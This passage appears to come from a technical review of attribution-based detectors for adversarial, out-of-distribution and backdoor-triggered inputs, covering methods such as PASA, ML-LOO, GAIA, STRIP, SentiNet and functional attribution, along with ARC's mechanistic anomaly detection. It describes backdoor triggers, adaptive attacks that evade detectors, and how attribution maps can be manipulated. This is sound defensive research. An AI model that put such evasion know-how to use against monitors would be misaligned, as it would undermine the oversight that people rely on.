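The theorem also has a limited scope. It requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not satisfy this. The theorem does not cover natural OOD inputs, since no attacker is searching for the worst case. It also places no limit on how well a detector can do against crude or careless attacks, which may be most of the attacks an operator faces.

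A guarantee against informed attackers is possible for small changes, but it usually costs many false alarms. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the margin, the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. Suppose that the difference between any two class scores can change by at most *K* per unit of distance. An attacker moves a correctly classified input *x* by at most ε, and a wrong class *w* overtakes the correct class *y*. Since *w* was not ahead of *y* at the start,

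$$\text{margin}(\hat x) \le S_w(\hat x) - S_y(\hat x) \le S_w(x) - S_y(x) + K\epsilon \le K\epsilon$$

A detector that flags every input with a margin of *Kε* or less will catch every successful attack within distance ε. This holds however the attacker found the change, so knowing how the detector works doesn't help the attacker.

The difficulty is that *K* is very large for ordinary networks. In experiments by Lorenz and colleagues, PGD made barely visible changes that left a classifier more confident in a wrong class than it normally is in the right one. If such changes are possible, *Kε* must exceed the margins of most normal inputs, so the detector will flag those as well. Zhang and colleagues replace *K* with an estimate made near each input, which reduces false alarms but weakens the guarantee. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors caught every attack tested within the chosen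 distance, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of those attacks.

Even with the estimate, one of their detectors flagged 93.6% of normal CIFAR-10 images at a Euclidean distance of 0.5. This doesn't conflict with Tramèr's theorem, because a system that rejects 93.6% of normal inputs is robust on at most 6.4% of them. As the theorem would suggest, making the classifier more robust improved the detector. Training the classifier to resist attacks lowered the false positive rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

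At smaller distances, the false positive rate is acceptable. For a transformer on ImageNet and a distance of 0.1, the detector caught all the attacks with a false positive rate of 3.6%, while the best competing detector without a guarantee caught 89.5% with a rate of 11.2%. But 0.1 is a very small distance. An ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, and if these run from 0 to 1, changing each by 4/255 produces a distance of about 6. Visible patches and most backdoor triggers are also well outside the limit. The guarantee also does not cover changes that alter only the attribution map and leave the prediction intact. A detector such as PASA, which also measures how the map responds to noise, has no guarantee.

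## Can an attribution map reveal that the input is abnormal?

An attribution map can reveal that an input is abnormal, but programs that measure the scores detect this more often than people who look at the map. In the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, when the model was given unfamiliar dog breeds, participants judged it by its labels rather than its maps. Detectors that calculate simple statistics from attribution scores reach AUROCs above 0.9 on many attacks, although the results vary widely with the attack, the dataset and the network.

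A person looking at a map has less information than a detector, which can compare the raw scores with those of thousands of normal inputs. Software for drawing heat maps often scales the colours to the largest score, so a map whose scores are all ten times larger than usual looks the same as a normal one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, report that they could see the difference between normal and adversarial maps with the naked eye, but their example puts the map of an attacked image next to the map of the original, which someone who receives an attacked image doesn't have.

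### The spread of leave-one-out scores

Yang and colleagues calculate leave-one-out scores from the probability of the predicted class *c*:

$$\phi_i(x) = P_c(x) - P_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the input with feature *i* set to zero. These scores tend to vary more on adversarial images. The detector measures this variation with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

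Suppose eight features of a normal image have attribution scores of −0.01, 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.60. The interquartile range is 0.01, and the one large score doesn't affect it. An attacked image with scores of −0.30, −0.20, −0.20, −0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15 has an interquartile range of 0.30. If 95% of normal images have an interquartile range below 0.05 and the detector uses that value as its threshold, it flags the attacked image.

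The researchers suspect that attacks push images into an unstable region, where many pixels can change the decision. Softmax may explain part of the effect more simply. If removing a pixel lowers the predicted class's lead in a two-class classifier from 8 logits to 7.8, the probability of that class falls by 0.00007. If the lead drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the probability falls by 0.048, about 650 times as much. An attack that stops just past the boundary between two classes leaves a small lead, so all the scores grow. To that extent, the spread of the scores only measures low confidence, which the softmax score already captures. Attacks that continue until the classifier is confident in the wrong class should then be harder to detect, and Yang and colleagues found that they are.

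Yang and colleagues address this by also calculating leave-one-out scores for neurons in the middle layers, using the change in each neuron's output instead of the change in probability. They expected these layers to retain some of the uncertainty that a confident final output does not show. In this full version, called ML-LOO, each neuron gives one interquartile range, and a logistic regression combines the ranges into a single abnormality score. The simple version needs only normal inputs to set its threshold, but they fitted the logistic regression to 1,000 adversarial images and the 1,000 originals.

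The table shows AUROCs for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The middle column gives results for a detector trained on the same attack used in the test, and the last column gives results for one trained only on the Carlini–Wagner attack. JSMA changes a small number of pixels, and the boundary attack uses only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients.

| Attack in the test | Trained on the same attack | Trained on Carlini–Wagner |
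|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| PGD | 0.999 | 0.879 |
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.796 |
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Boundary attack | 0.997 | 0.994 |

The detector trained on Carlini–Wagner images transferred almost perfectly to three other attacks but less well to PGD and FGSM. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught only 14% of the FGSM images.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the Carlini–Wagner attack so that attacked and normal images had similar ranges of confidence. On this mixture, ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a Mahalanobis detector. The attribution scores therefore contain information beyond the model's confidence.

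The same detector, trained on the mixture, reached an AUROC of only 0.71 on low-confidence attacks. These appear to be the same attacks as in the first row of the table, because one comparison detector has identical results on both. If so, changing only the training examples lowered the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.71. An operator who has to guess which attacks to train on should expect results closer to the lower figure.

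### PASA

A detector that needs attacks for training may fail on attacks that it hasn't learned. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, set their thresholds with normal inputs only. Their detector adds random noise to the input and measures how much the logits and the attribution map change. If $\tilde x$ is the noisy copy, the two scores are

$$\delta_1 = \sum_c \lvert S_c(\tilde x) - S_c(x) \rvert, \qquad \delta_2 = \sum_i \lvert \mathrm{IG}_i(\tilde x) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x) \rvert$$

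Both integrated-gradients maps use the same reference input. The researchers calculated the scores for 5,000 normal images and chose thresholds that would flag 1%, 5% or 10% of normal inputs.

For example, suppose noise changes a normal photograph's logits from (9, 3, 1) to (6, 4, 2), and an attacked photograph's from (14, 2, 1) to (13, 2, 2). Then $\delta_1$ is 5 for the normal photograph and 2 for the attacked one. If 95% of normal photographs score above 3, the attacked one stands out because its logits are unusually stable.

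The paper gives two versions of the rule for combining the scores. One flags an input if either score is abnormal, and the other only if both are. With a 5% false positive rate for each score, the first rule would flag 9.75% of normal inputs and the second 0.25% if the scores were independent. The scores are related, so the gap is smaller, but anyone using the detector has to settle which rule applies.

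The next table gives AUROCs averaged over 14 attack settings. The last column shows results from a retest of Yang and colleagues' interquartile range, calculated from integrated gradients.

| Dataset and network | PASA | MagNet | Feature squeezing | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
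| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The weak results in the last column don't refute ML-LOO. The retest didn't use the middle layers or train on any attacks, and Yang and colleagues had already found integrated gradients less effective for this purpose than leave-one-out.

PASA's averages include attacks that could change each pixel by as much as 64 on the scale of 0 to 255, a quarter of the brightness range. For the smallest changes, of up to 8, the AUROCs on the CIFAR-10 networks were 0.63 to 0.74 for VGG and 0.75 to 0.87 for ResNet. The detector also did poorly when the attack limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, with an AUROC of 0.59 in one such test on the ResNet.

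PASA failed most clearly on the digits. Against BIM, an iterative attack closely related to PGD, its AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.62, while MagNet's was between 0.83 and 0.95. Bhusal and colleagues blame the low resolution of the digits, which gives integrated gradients few pixels to work with. But PASA reached 0.98 or 0.99 against PGD on the same digits, so resolution can't be the whole explanation. PGD starts from a random change and took 40 steps in these experiments, while BIM took 10, and either difference might help explain the gap.

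### Do PASA's claims hold up?

Noise changes the logits and maps of attacked images more than those of normal images on the digits, but less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A detector that flags large changes would therefore work on the digits but do worse than chance on the photographs. Since the AUROCs for CIFAR-10 are well above 0.5, the researchers must have reversed the direction of the test for that dataset. An operator can't tell from normal images alone which direction is right. They could flag both unusually large and small changes, but would then have to divide the permitted false alarms between the two.

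Part of PASA's lead over other detectors probably comes from testing them in a fixed direction. Feature squeezing, for example, had an AUROC of 0.13 against one of the strongest attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Reversing its scores would have raised this to 0.87.

Bhusal and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that normal photographs lie close to the boundaries between classes, so noise easily disturbs the prediction, while attacked photographs lie far from any boundary. The results partly fit this account, because larger attacks on CIFAR-10 produced images that were more stable under noise. But the amount of noise also differed, with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the pixel range on the digits and 15% on CIFAR-10. Weak noise tests how the network behaves near the image, whereas strong noise can hide what the image shows, so the difference in noise may partly explain the reversal.

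The choice of noise level also weakens the claim that the method is unsupervised, meaning that it can be set up without adversarial examples. The thresholds come from normal data, but the researchers chose the noise level by testing several and keeping the one that best separated normal from adversarial images. An operator facing an unknown attack would have to choose the level using other attacks and hope that it still works.

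The paper supports the use of attribution with a derivation for a network with one layer, $F(x) = H(\sum_i w_i x_i)$. On the straight path from the reference input $x'$ to $x$, the gradient for feature *i* is always $w_i$ times a factor that all features share. The features therefore divide the total change in output in fixed proportions:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \big[F(x) - F(x')\big] \, \frac{w_i (x_i - x'_i)}{\sum_j w_j (x_j - x'_j)}$$

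Bhusal and colleagues conclude from this formula that $\delta_2$ is proportional to the change in the model's output, but this isn't true in general, because the factor relating them depends on the noise. In the linear model $F = x_1 + x_2$, noise of (0.1, −0.1) leaves the output unchanged but raises one attribution by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, so $\delta_2$ is 0.2. If the two were proportional, the attribution score would be nearly redundant, because $\delta_1$ already measures changes in the output.

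Completeness gives a weaker relation that holds for deep networks too, because the changes in the attributions must sum to the change in output. If both maps explain the same class,

$$\delta_2 = \sum_i \lvert \mathrm{IG}_i(\tilde x) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x) \rvert \ge \lvert F(\tilde x) - F(x) \rvert$$

The attribution score thus includes the change in the class's output, but it could be useful because it also includes any movement of credit between features that leaves the output the same. On the CIFAR-10 VGG network, the logit score alone did better than the attribution score alone. On the ResNet, the attribution score alone did almost as well as both together. On ImageNet, the combination was clearly better than either score. These experiments are better evidence for using attribution than the derivation is.

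None of the attacks described so far were designed to evade the detector. When Bhusal and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet with full knowledge of PASA, PASA's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.69, and every attacked image still fooled the classifier. Preparing each image took 28 seconds instead of 0.07, which would do little to deter an attacker who needs only one successful image. A more effective attack might exist, so 0.69 is an upper limit on PASA's worst-case AUROC.

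How well the detector resists such attackers also depends on the attribution method. Earlier detectors such as ExAD train additional models on maps from several attribution methods, using both normal and attacked images. Bhusal and colleagues cite the ExAD paper's finding that attackers can fool the detector by making some kinds of map, including those from guided backpropagation, look normal. Integrated gradients was more resistant, as Ghorbani and colleagues also found when they attacked the maps themselves. All the attacks in the PASA experiments change the prediction, so it is unclear whether $\delta_2$ would detect an image altered to change only the map.

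PASA also works on records of network traffic, where a classifier separates attacks from ordinary use. It detected five kinds of adversarial change with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for the interquartile range of integrated gradients. However, the researchers changed the values in the table directly, and real traffic might not be able to produce some of the resulting records. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) presents a method for internet-connected devices that uses the SHAP scores of a traffic record as a fingerprint to tell clean records from altered ones.

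### Gradients in the inner layers

*GAIA* (2023) detects OOD inputs using the gradients that methods such as Grad-CAM build their maps from. These are derivatives of a class score with respect to activations in an inner layer, not pixels. In a convolutional network, each layer's activations form a stack of grids called channels. The paper reports that OOD inputs produce fewer gradients that are exactly zero, and that some channels have unusually large average gradients.

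One version of the detector, GAIA-Z, counts the gradients that are not zero. For channel *k* of layer *l*, with *W* × *H* cells and activations *A*, it computes the share

$$z_{lk} = \frac{1}{WH} \, \#\Big\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{lk}_{ij}} \neq 0\Big\}$$

and then combines all channels and layers into one score:

$$a(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{l,k} z_{lk}^2}$$

Suppose a network has two channels with four cells each. If a normal image has one non-zero gradient in one channel and none in the other, its score is 0.25. If an unfamiliar image has three non-zero gradients in one channel and two in the other, its score is $\sqrt{0.75^2 + 0.5^2}$, or 0.90.

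The paper argues that a feature receives no attribution if its gradient is zero throughout the analysis, so a map with few zeros spreads importance over many features. This doesn't explain why OOD inputs should have fewer zeros, which has only been observed. A zero gradient at one point also doesn't show that a feature is unimportant, as in the flat example by Sundararajan and colleagues. GAIA-Z therefore measures something about the state of the network rather than the number of important features.

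The other version, GAIA-A, uses the average gradient of each channel. It splits the calculation at the network's last grid of activations, and divides the average gradient before that point by the square root of the average gradient after it:

$$m_{lk} = \frac{\lvert \text{average gradient from channel } k \text{ to the last grid} \rvert}{\sqrt{\lvert \text{average gradient from the last grid to the output} \rvert}}$$

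The output here is the sum of the log probabilities of all *C* classes, not the score of the predicted class. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class *j* is $1 - C P_j$. With three classes and probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the derivatives are −1.7, 0.85 and 0.85. When all the probabilities are equal, every derivative is zero. The denominator therefore tends to shrink when the classifier is unsure, which raises the abnormality score. As with leave-one-out scores, part of the signal probably comes from low confidence.

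The following table gives average miss rates for OOD images. The last column shows the best of the other detectors in each comparison.

| Training data and network | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | Energy | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 3% | 13% | 40% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40 | 18% | 19% | 40% | 37% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 29% | 69% | 83% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40 | 39% | 36% | 82% | 66% |
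| ImageNet, BiT-S | 53% | 37% | 71% | 32% |

Both versions did very well on small images, and neither needs training data or attacks to calculate its score. On ImageNet, another detector did better, although its result depended on careful tuning. These results are averages, and performance varied widely between kinds of OOD image. With the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z missed 15% of house numbers but 87% of images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects and animals. Only one of the eleven detectors missed more of the Tiny ImageNet images, so the method may be least useful when unfamiliar images resemble the training data.

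Much of GAIA-A's success comes from information about classes other than the predicted one, which an ordinary attribution map usually leaves out. In another experiment, when GAIA-A used only the gradients of the predicted class, it missed 71% of OOD images on ImageNet instead of 37%.

*GAIA* also performs worse on vision transformers. The paper attributes this to their position encoding, which makes attribution harder. For GAIA-Z, the activation function is probably another reason. Exact zeros arise largely because ReLU blocks the gradient of any neuron with a negative input. Most vision transformers use a smooth function instead, whose derivative is almost never exactly zero, so the count of nonzero values would be close to its maximum for most inputs.

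*Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) relies on the gradients of the predicted class's score, which point in similar directions near a normal input but often conflict near an OOD input. The method uses this attribution signal to suppress the activations that inflate an OOD input's score. To save time, it estimates the new logits with a linear approximation instead of running the network again. Suppressing these activations removes misplaced confidence, so an ordinary output-based score can then detect the OOD input.

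### A guarantee that altered features rank highly

None of these detectors comes with a guarantee. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) proves a result about where altered features appear in the map, rather than about detection. If an attacker changes the prediction and tries to keep the altered features out of the list of important ones, at least some of those features must, under certain conditions, still appear near the top of the ranking.

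The method works only with a particular type of classifier. From an input with *d* features, the system draws many random subsets of *k* features, hides the rest, and asks an ordinary classifier for a class each time. The class with the most votes wins. The attribution of feature *i* to the winning class *y* is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{k} \Pr(i \in z \text{ and } h(z) = y) = \frac{1}{d} \Pr(h(z) = y \mid i \in z)$$

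where *z* is a random subset and *h*(*z*) is its vote. Each subset that votes for *y* divides its vote equally among its features. Suppose there are three features and subsets of two. If the subsets {1, 2} and {1, 3} vote for the winner and {2, 3} doesn't, feature 1 receives 1/3 and the others 1/6 each. The scores add up to 2/3, the winner's share of the vote. Wang and Jia also prove that these scores rank the features in the same order as the Shapley values of the whole voting system, which would take far more computation.

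The guarantee holds because an attacker can only change the votes of subsets that contain an altered feature. For example, suppose a review has 20 words and each subset shows four of them. Three quarters of the votes are "positive" and one quarter are "negative". The negative votes are spread evenly across the words, so each word has a score of 0.0125 for "negative". An attacker then replaces two words and changes the verdict to negative.

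1. At least a quarter of all subsets must have switched to "negative". Each contains an altered word and gives it a quarter of its vote, so the combined score of the two words rises by at least 0.25/4, or 0.0625.
2. No word can score more than 1/20, or 0.05, so neither altered word can have gained more than 0.0375. The other must have gained at least 0.025, which gives each of them a final score of at least 0.0375.
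3. An unaltered word shares only 30% of its subsets with an altered one. It can gain at most 0.015 and end at about 0.027.

The two altered words must therefore be the two highest-ranked words for "negative". In general, if Δ is the original winner's lead over the new winner, the altered features' combined score must rise by at least Δ/(2*k*). The guarantee is strongest when the original vote was decisive, the attacker changes few features, each subset is small, and the new winner's original votes were evenly spread. If those votes were uneven, an attacker could pick features with very low scores, which would still rank low after rising.

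Wang and Jia also applied the method to images, using square patches as features and hiding 95% of them in each subset. The table shows the average share of altered patches that must appear among the top 5%, according to their theorem.

| Dataset | 1 altered patch | 3 altered patches | 5 altered patches | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| ImageNette (10 ImageNet classes) | 96% | 89% | 84% | 94% |
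| ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 86% | 74% | 63% | 70% |

The percentages for these image datasets, which have 10 or 100 classes, are not fully proved, because the proof assumes that the new winner must gain votes. This is guaranteed only with two classes. If three classes have 50, 40 and 10 votes and the attacker moves 20 votes from the first to the third, the counts become 30, 40 and 30. The second class wins without gaining a vote, so the altered features need not rank highly for it. The proof also leaves out subsets that switch away from the new winner, which can matter if they contain several altered features.

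Even a repaired theorem would hold only if the attack changes the voting system's prediction and alters no more than the stated number of features. The bound depends on the votes for the unaltered input, so a developer can calculate it for a test set in advance, but someone who receives an altered input can't calculate it for that input. Because the system samples subsets instead of trying them all, the result holds with a chosen level of confidence, which was 99% in the experiments on text.

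In practical tests, which offer no guarantee, an attack replaced words with synonyms. The ten highest-ranked words included on average 84% of the replaced words in short film reviews, 53% in news items and 29% in long film reviews. The attack replaced about 14 words in each long review, so the top ten couldn't have included them all. When words were ranked by ordinary Shapley values, calculated for the underlying classifier instead of the voting system, the top ten included 86%, 52% and 24%, so the method's advantage in these tests was small.

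EnsembleSHAP also doesn't detect abnormal inputs by itself, because normal inputs have a top 5% of features too. An investigator who has another reason to suspect tampering can use the ranking to decide where to look.

### Measuring before showing

A system that uses attribution to detect abnormal inputs has to compute the attribution map before it knows whether the input is normal. At this stage the scores are a measurement, and nobody needs to see the map until the input has passed. The scores don't have to be faithful to the model. A map that explains an unfamiliar image badly can still reveal that the image is abnormal, as long as maps of normal images don't have the same flaws. For the same reason, the map of an input that passes may still be unfaithful.

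The computation needed to measure each input differs greatly between methods. Leave-one-out runs the model once per feature. If each colour value counts as a feature, that means about 3,000 runs for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,000 for an ImageNet one. PASA needs two integrated-gradients maps, each of which takes its own series of gradient steps. In Bhusal and colleagues' tests, it took 0.016 seconds per image, about twice as long as feature squeezing and 22 times as long as MagNet. GAIA needs only gradients from backward passes through the network and can process many images at once.

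EnsembleSHAP adds about 0.03 seconds per text because it reuses votes that the classifier has already collected. But collecting such votes took 10,000 runs per image in the experiments with patches, so the method adds little computation only for someone who already uses this kind of classifier.

PASA computes attribution maps for both the original input and the noisy copy, so if the input passes, the system can show the reader the original's map without computing it again. GAIA's gradients don't form a map of the input, so the operator has to run a separate attribution method afterwards.

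## How are hidden triggers found when the input looks normal?

A backdoored model processes a triggered input differently from a normal one, even when both the input and the output look ordinary. Several detectors test for this difference by perturbing the input or the model's weights and checking whether the prediction responds as it would for a normal input. They catch most of the triggers that researchers have planted in image classifiers. Results on language models are mixed, partly because a trigger can work through the same parts of the network as ordinary text.

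### Normal outputs for abnormal reasons

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a face recognition system whose trigger is a pair of black-rimmed glasses. The model identifies anyone who wears them as one particular person with access to sensitive information. A face with glasses is a normal input and that person's name is a normal output, so neither reveals the attack.

In 2022, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the general problem of noticing such cases and called it mechanistic anomaly detection. The main example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay where it is. If a thief is about to swap the diamond for a perfect fake, the model predicts the same picture for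 a different reason.

In ARC's more formal version, *f*(*x*) is a number that describes the output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear. On normal data, *f* varies around its average for certain reasons. For a new input $x^*$, the detector must determine how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ those same reasons explain. This differs from outlier detection because a model can process an ordinary input abnormally or a strange input normally. Nobody had an adequate definition of a "reason" inside a network, and ARC was still working on one, so the detectors below use substitutes that are easier to measure.

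Backdoored models are convenient for testing detectors because the researcher who plants a trigger knows which inputs activate it, and even very small models can have backdoors. Detecting a trigger when it is used is also easier than searching a model for a backdoor beforehand, because the detector is given an input that contains the trigger. ARC suggests a harder version of the detection task in which the defender must commit to a detector before the attacker designs the backdoor.

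### Disturbing the input

Most triggers have to work on any image, so they must override whatever else the image shows. STRIP turns this strength against the attacker. It blends the input with *N* randomly chosen normal images, usually 100, and runs the classifier on each blend. If someone blends a handwritten 8 with other digits, the prediction changes from blend to blend. If the 8 carries a trigger for the class 7, the prediction tends to stay at 7. The score is the average entropy of the predictions:

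$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_c P_c(x_n) \log_2 P_c(x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the *n*-th blend, and a low score is suspicious. A blend with probabilities of 0.5 for two classes contributes an entropy of 1. If a trigger changes those probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy drops to 0.08.

The formula for the score measures how unsure the classifier is about each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe it as measuring how much the predicted class varies. If the classifier confidently classified three blends as 5, 3 and 0, the score would be zero, just as for a triggered image. The method works because a blend of two normal images usually leaves a classifier unsure. A classifier that stayed confident on such blends would cause false alarms.

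Setting the threshold requires only normal inputs. In one experiment on digits, their scores had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.026, which is 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, gives a false positive rate of 1%. At this threshold, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with a small square trigger. In the experiments with a heart-shaped trigger on digits, two triggers on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs, each with 2,000 triggered images, STRIP missed none.

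A trigger that works only on images from certain classes is harder for STRIP to catch, because blending the input with other images can remove the content the trigger depends on. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 backdoor that succeeded on 98% of images from seven source classes, but on fewer than 20% of ships and trucks. STRIP's scores still differed between normal and triggered images, but Gao and colleagues considered the method ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has some triggered examples.

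Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, use an attribution map to choose a suspicious region and then test whether that region controls the prediction:

1. Grad-CAM marks the region that supports the predicted class. SentiNet also makes maps for other classes that parts of the image suggest, and subtracts them to trim away ordinary content.
2. It pastes the marked region onto 100 normal images and counts how many of them the model now assigns to the class it predicted for the input.
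3. It fills the same region with random noise, pastes that onto the normal images, and records the model's average confidence.

The third step controls for the size of the region. A large region can change a prediction by covering the object underneath, but then noise of the same shape should lower the model's confidence too. A trigger changes most of the predictions, while noise in its place barely lowers confidence. The detector fits a curve relating the share of predictions changed to the model's confidence under noise for normal images, and flags inputs that lie well beyond it.

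| Attack | Attacks detected | Normal inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Square trigger in a face recognition model | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Yellow flower as a trigger on stop signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial patch on ImageNet photographs | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch filmed next to a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on stop signs to that network's coarse Grad-CAM maps, which probably include parts of the image unrelated to the trigger. The map is only used to choose a candidate region, so the method will likely miss the trigger if the map highlights the wrong place.

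An attacker might therefore try to manipulate the map. Chou and colleagues could reshape it at will by changing the whole image, but changing only a patch affected the map only near that patch. Making the patch less prominent in the map also made it less effective at fooling the model. SentiNet assumes that the trigger is small and in one piece. STRIP can handle larger triggers, and it separated normal from triggered images perfectly when a faint cartoon covered the entire picture. The margin was narrow, though, with triggered images scoring at most 0.0024 and normal ones at least 0.0035.

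### Disturbing the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make small changes to the model rather than the input. Their method measures how well the model's behaviour on trusted inputs, which it processes normally, accounts for its behaviour on a new input. This isn't feature attribution, because it doesn't score parts of the input. The idea comes from influence functions, which estimate how one training example affects a model's behaviour on another input.

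The detector works as follows:

1. It takes the model's own prediction for each trusted input and for the new input, and treats that prediction as the correct label.
2. Starting from the trained weights, it takes many small steps. Each step combines random noise, a push towards lower loss on a separate set of normal inputs, and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. After each step it records the loss on every input, which rises as the model becomes less sure of its original prediction.
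4. It checks whether the loss on the new input rose and fell together with the losses on the trusted ones.

In the simplest version, the score is the average correlation with the *m* trusted inputs $z_j$:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{Corr}\big(\ell_x, \ell_{z_j}\big)$$

where $\ell_x$ is the list of losses on *x*, one for each set of weights. A low score is suspicious. Suppose that over four steps the loss on a trusted photograph of an airplane is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. A normal airplane with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0.99 with it. A triggered image that the model labels "airplane", with losses of 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, has a correlation of 0.13.

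Correlation ignores how large the changes are, but triggered inputs often have higher and more variable losses. Another version therefore uses the concordance coefficient,

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_x, \ell_z)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell_x) + \mathrm{Var}(\ell_z) + (\bar\ell_x - \bar\ell_z)^2}$$

which also falls when two lists differ in mean or spread. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation of 1 but a concordance of only 0.36. This version averages the coefficient within each class of trusted inputs and keeps the highest average, since a normal input should resemble at least one class.

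### Why a backdoor should move separately

Keenan and colleagues explain the method using the shape of the loss on trusted data. A small change to the weights raises this loss steeply in some directions, called sharp, and hardly at all in others, called flat. An attacker who wants the model to keep working on normal inputs has to build the backdoor mostly from changes in flat directions, so the losses on normal and triggered inputs depend on different changes to the weights.

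For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_x, \ell_z) \approx \sum_i \frac{g_i(x)\, g_i(z)}{\beta \lambda_i + \gamma}$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is the slope of the loss on *x* in direction *i*, and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. β controls how strongly the steps are kept from raising the normal loss, and γ controls how strongly they pull the weights back toward their original values. The denominator is small in flat directions, where the curvature is low, so the weights move further in those directions.

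In an example with one sharp direction of curvature 9 and one flat direction of curvature 0, setting β and γ to 1 gives the two terms weights of 0.1 and 1. The example's slopes are (1, 0) for a trusted input, (1, 0.1) for a normal test input and (0.5, 1) for a triggered one. The normal input's correlation with the trusted input is 0.95. The triggered input's slope in the sharp direction is half the trusted input's, but its correlation is only 0.16 because its loss changes mainly along the flat direction.

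Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation doesn't strictly hold for real neural networks and offer the argument as intuition. They checked it on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. For normal inputs, 90% of the slopes' energy was in the 208 sharpest directions, while for triggered inputs it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share. Their formula predicts successful detection when a ratio exceeds 1, and the measured value was 1.15. Because the margin is thin and the network is tiny, most of the evidence for the method comes from the detection experiments.

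### Results on backdoored models

For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues report the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which combines the drop in the attack's success rate with the drop in accuracy on normal images:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \text{drop in attack success}) - \max(0, \text{drop in accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence that does nothing has a rating of 0.5. If an attack always succeeds without the defence, and the defence lowers accuracy by four percentage points, then 10% of attacks still succeed at a rating of 0.93 and 30% at 0.83.

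The table shows average ratings for backdoors planted by altering 5% of the training data. The competing methods include detectors and methods that repair the model, such as ANP, which removes suspicious neurons. The last column is for a version that is given all the test inputs together.

| Dataset | STRIP | Best rival on that dataset | Functional attribution | With all inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
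| CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.93 (ANP) | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.88 (Neural Cleanse) | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.82 | 0.90 (ANP) | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.86 (STRIP) | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.83 | 0.83 (STRIP) | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Functional attribution leads mainly because it is consistent. ANP nearly matches it on CIFAR-10 but scores only 0.59 on Tiny ImageNet. Against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, STRIP scores 0.50 on CIFAR-10 while functional attribution scores 0.91. STRIP's blending probably destroys the warp, so the prediction changes as it would for a normal image.

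These ratings are optimistic because the researchers set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the highest rating, and finding that value requires knowing which inputs carry a trigger. They set STRIP's threshold the same way, so the comparison is fair, but an operator should expect lower ratings from both. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate on trusted inputs, as STRIP does.

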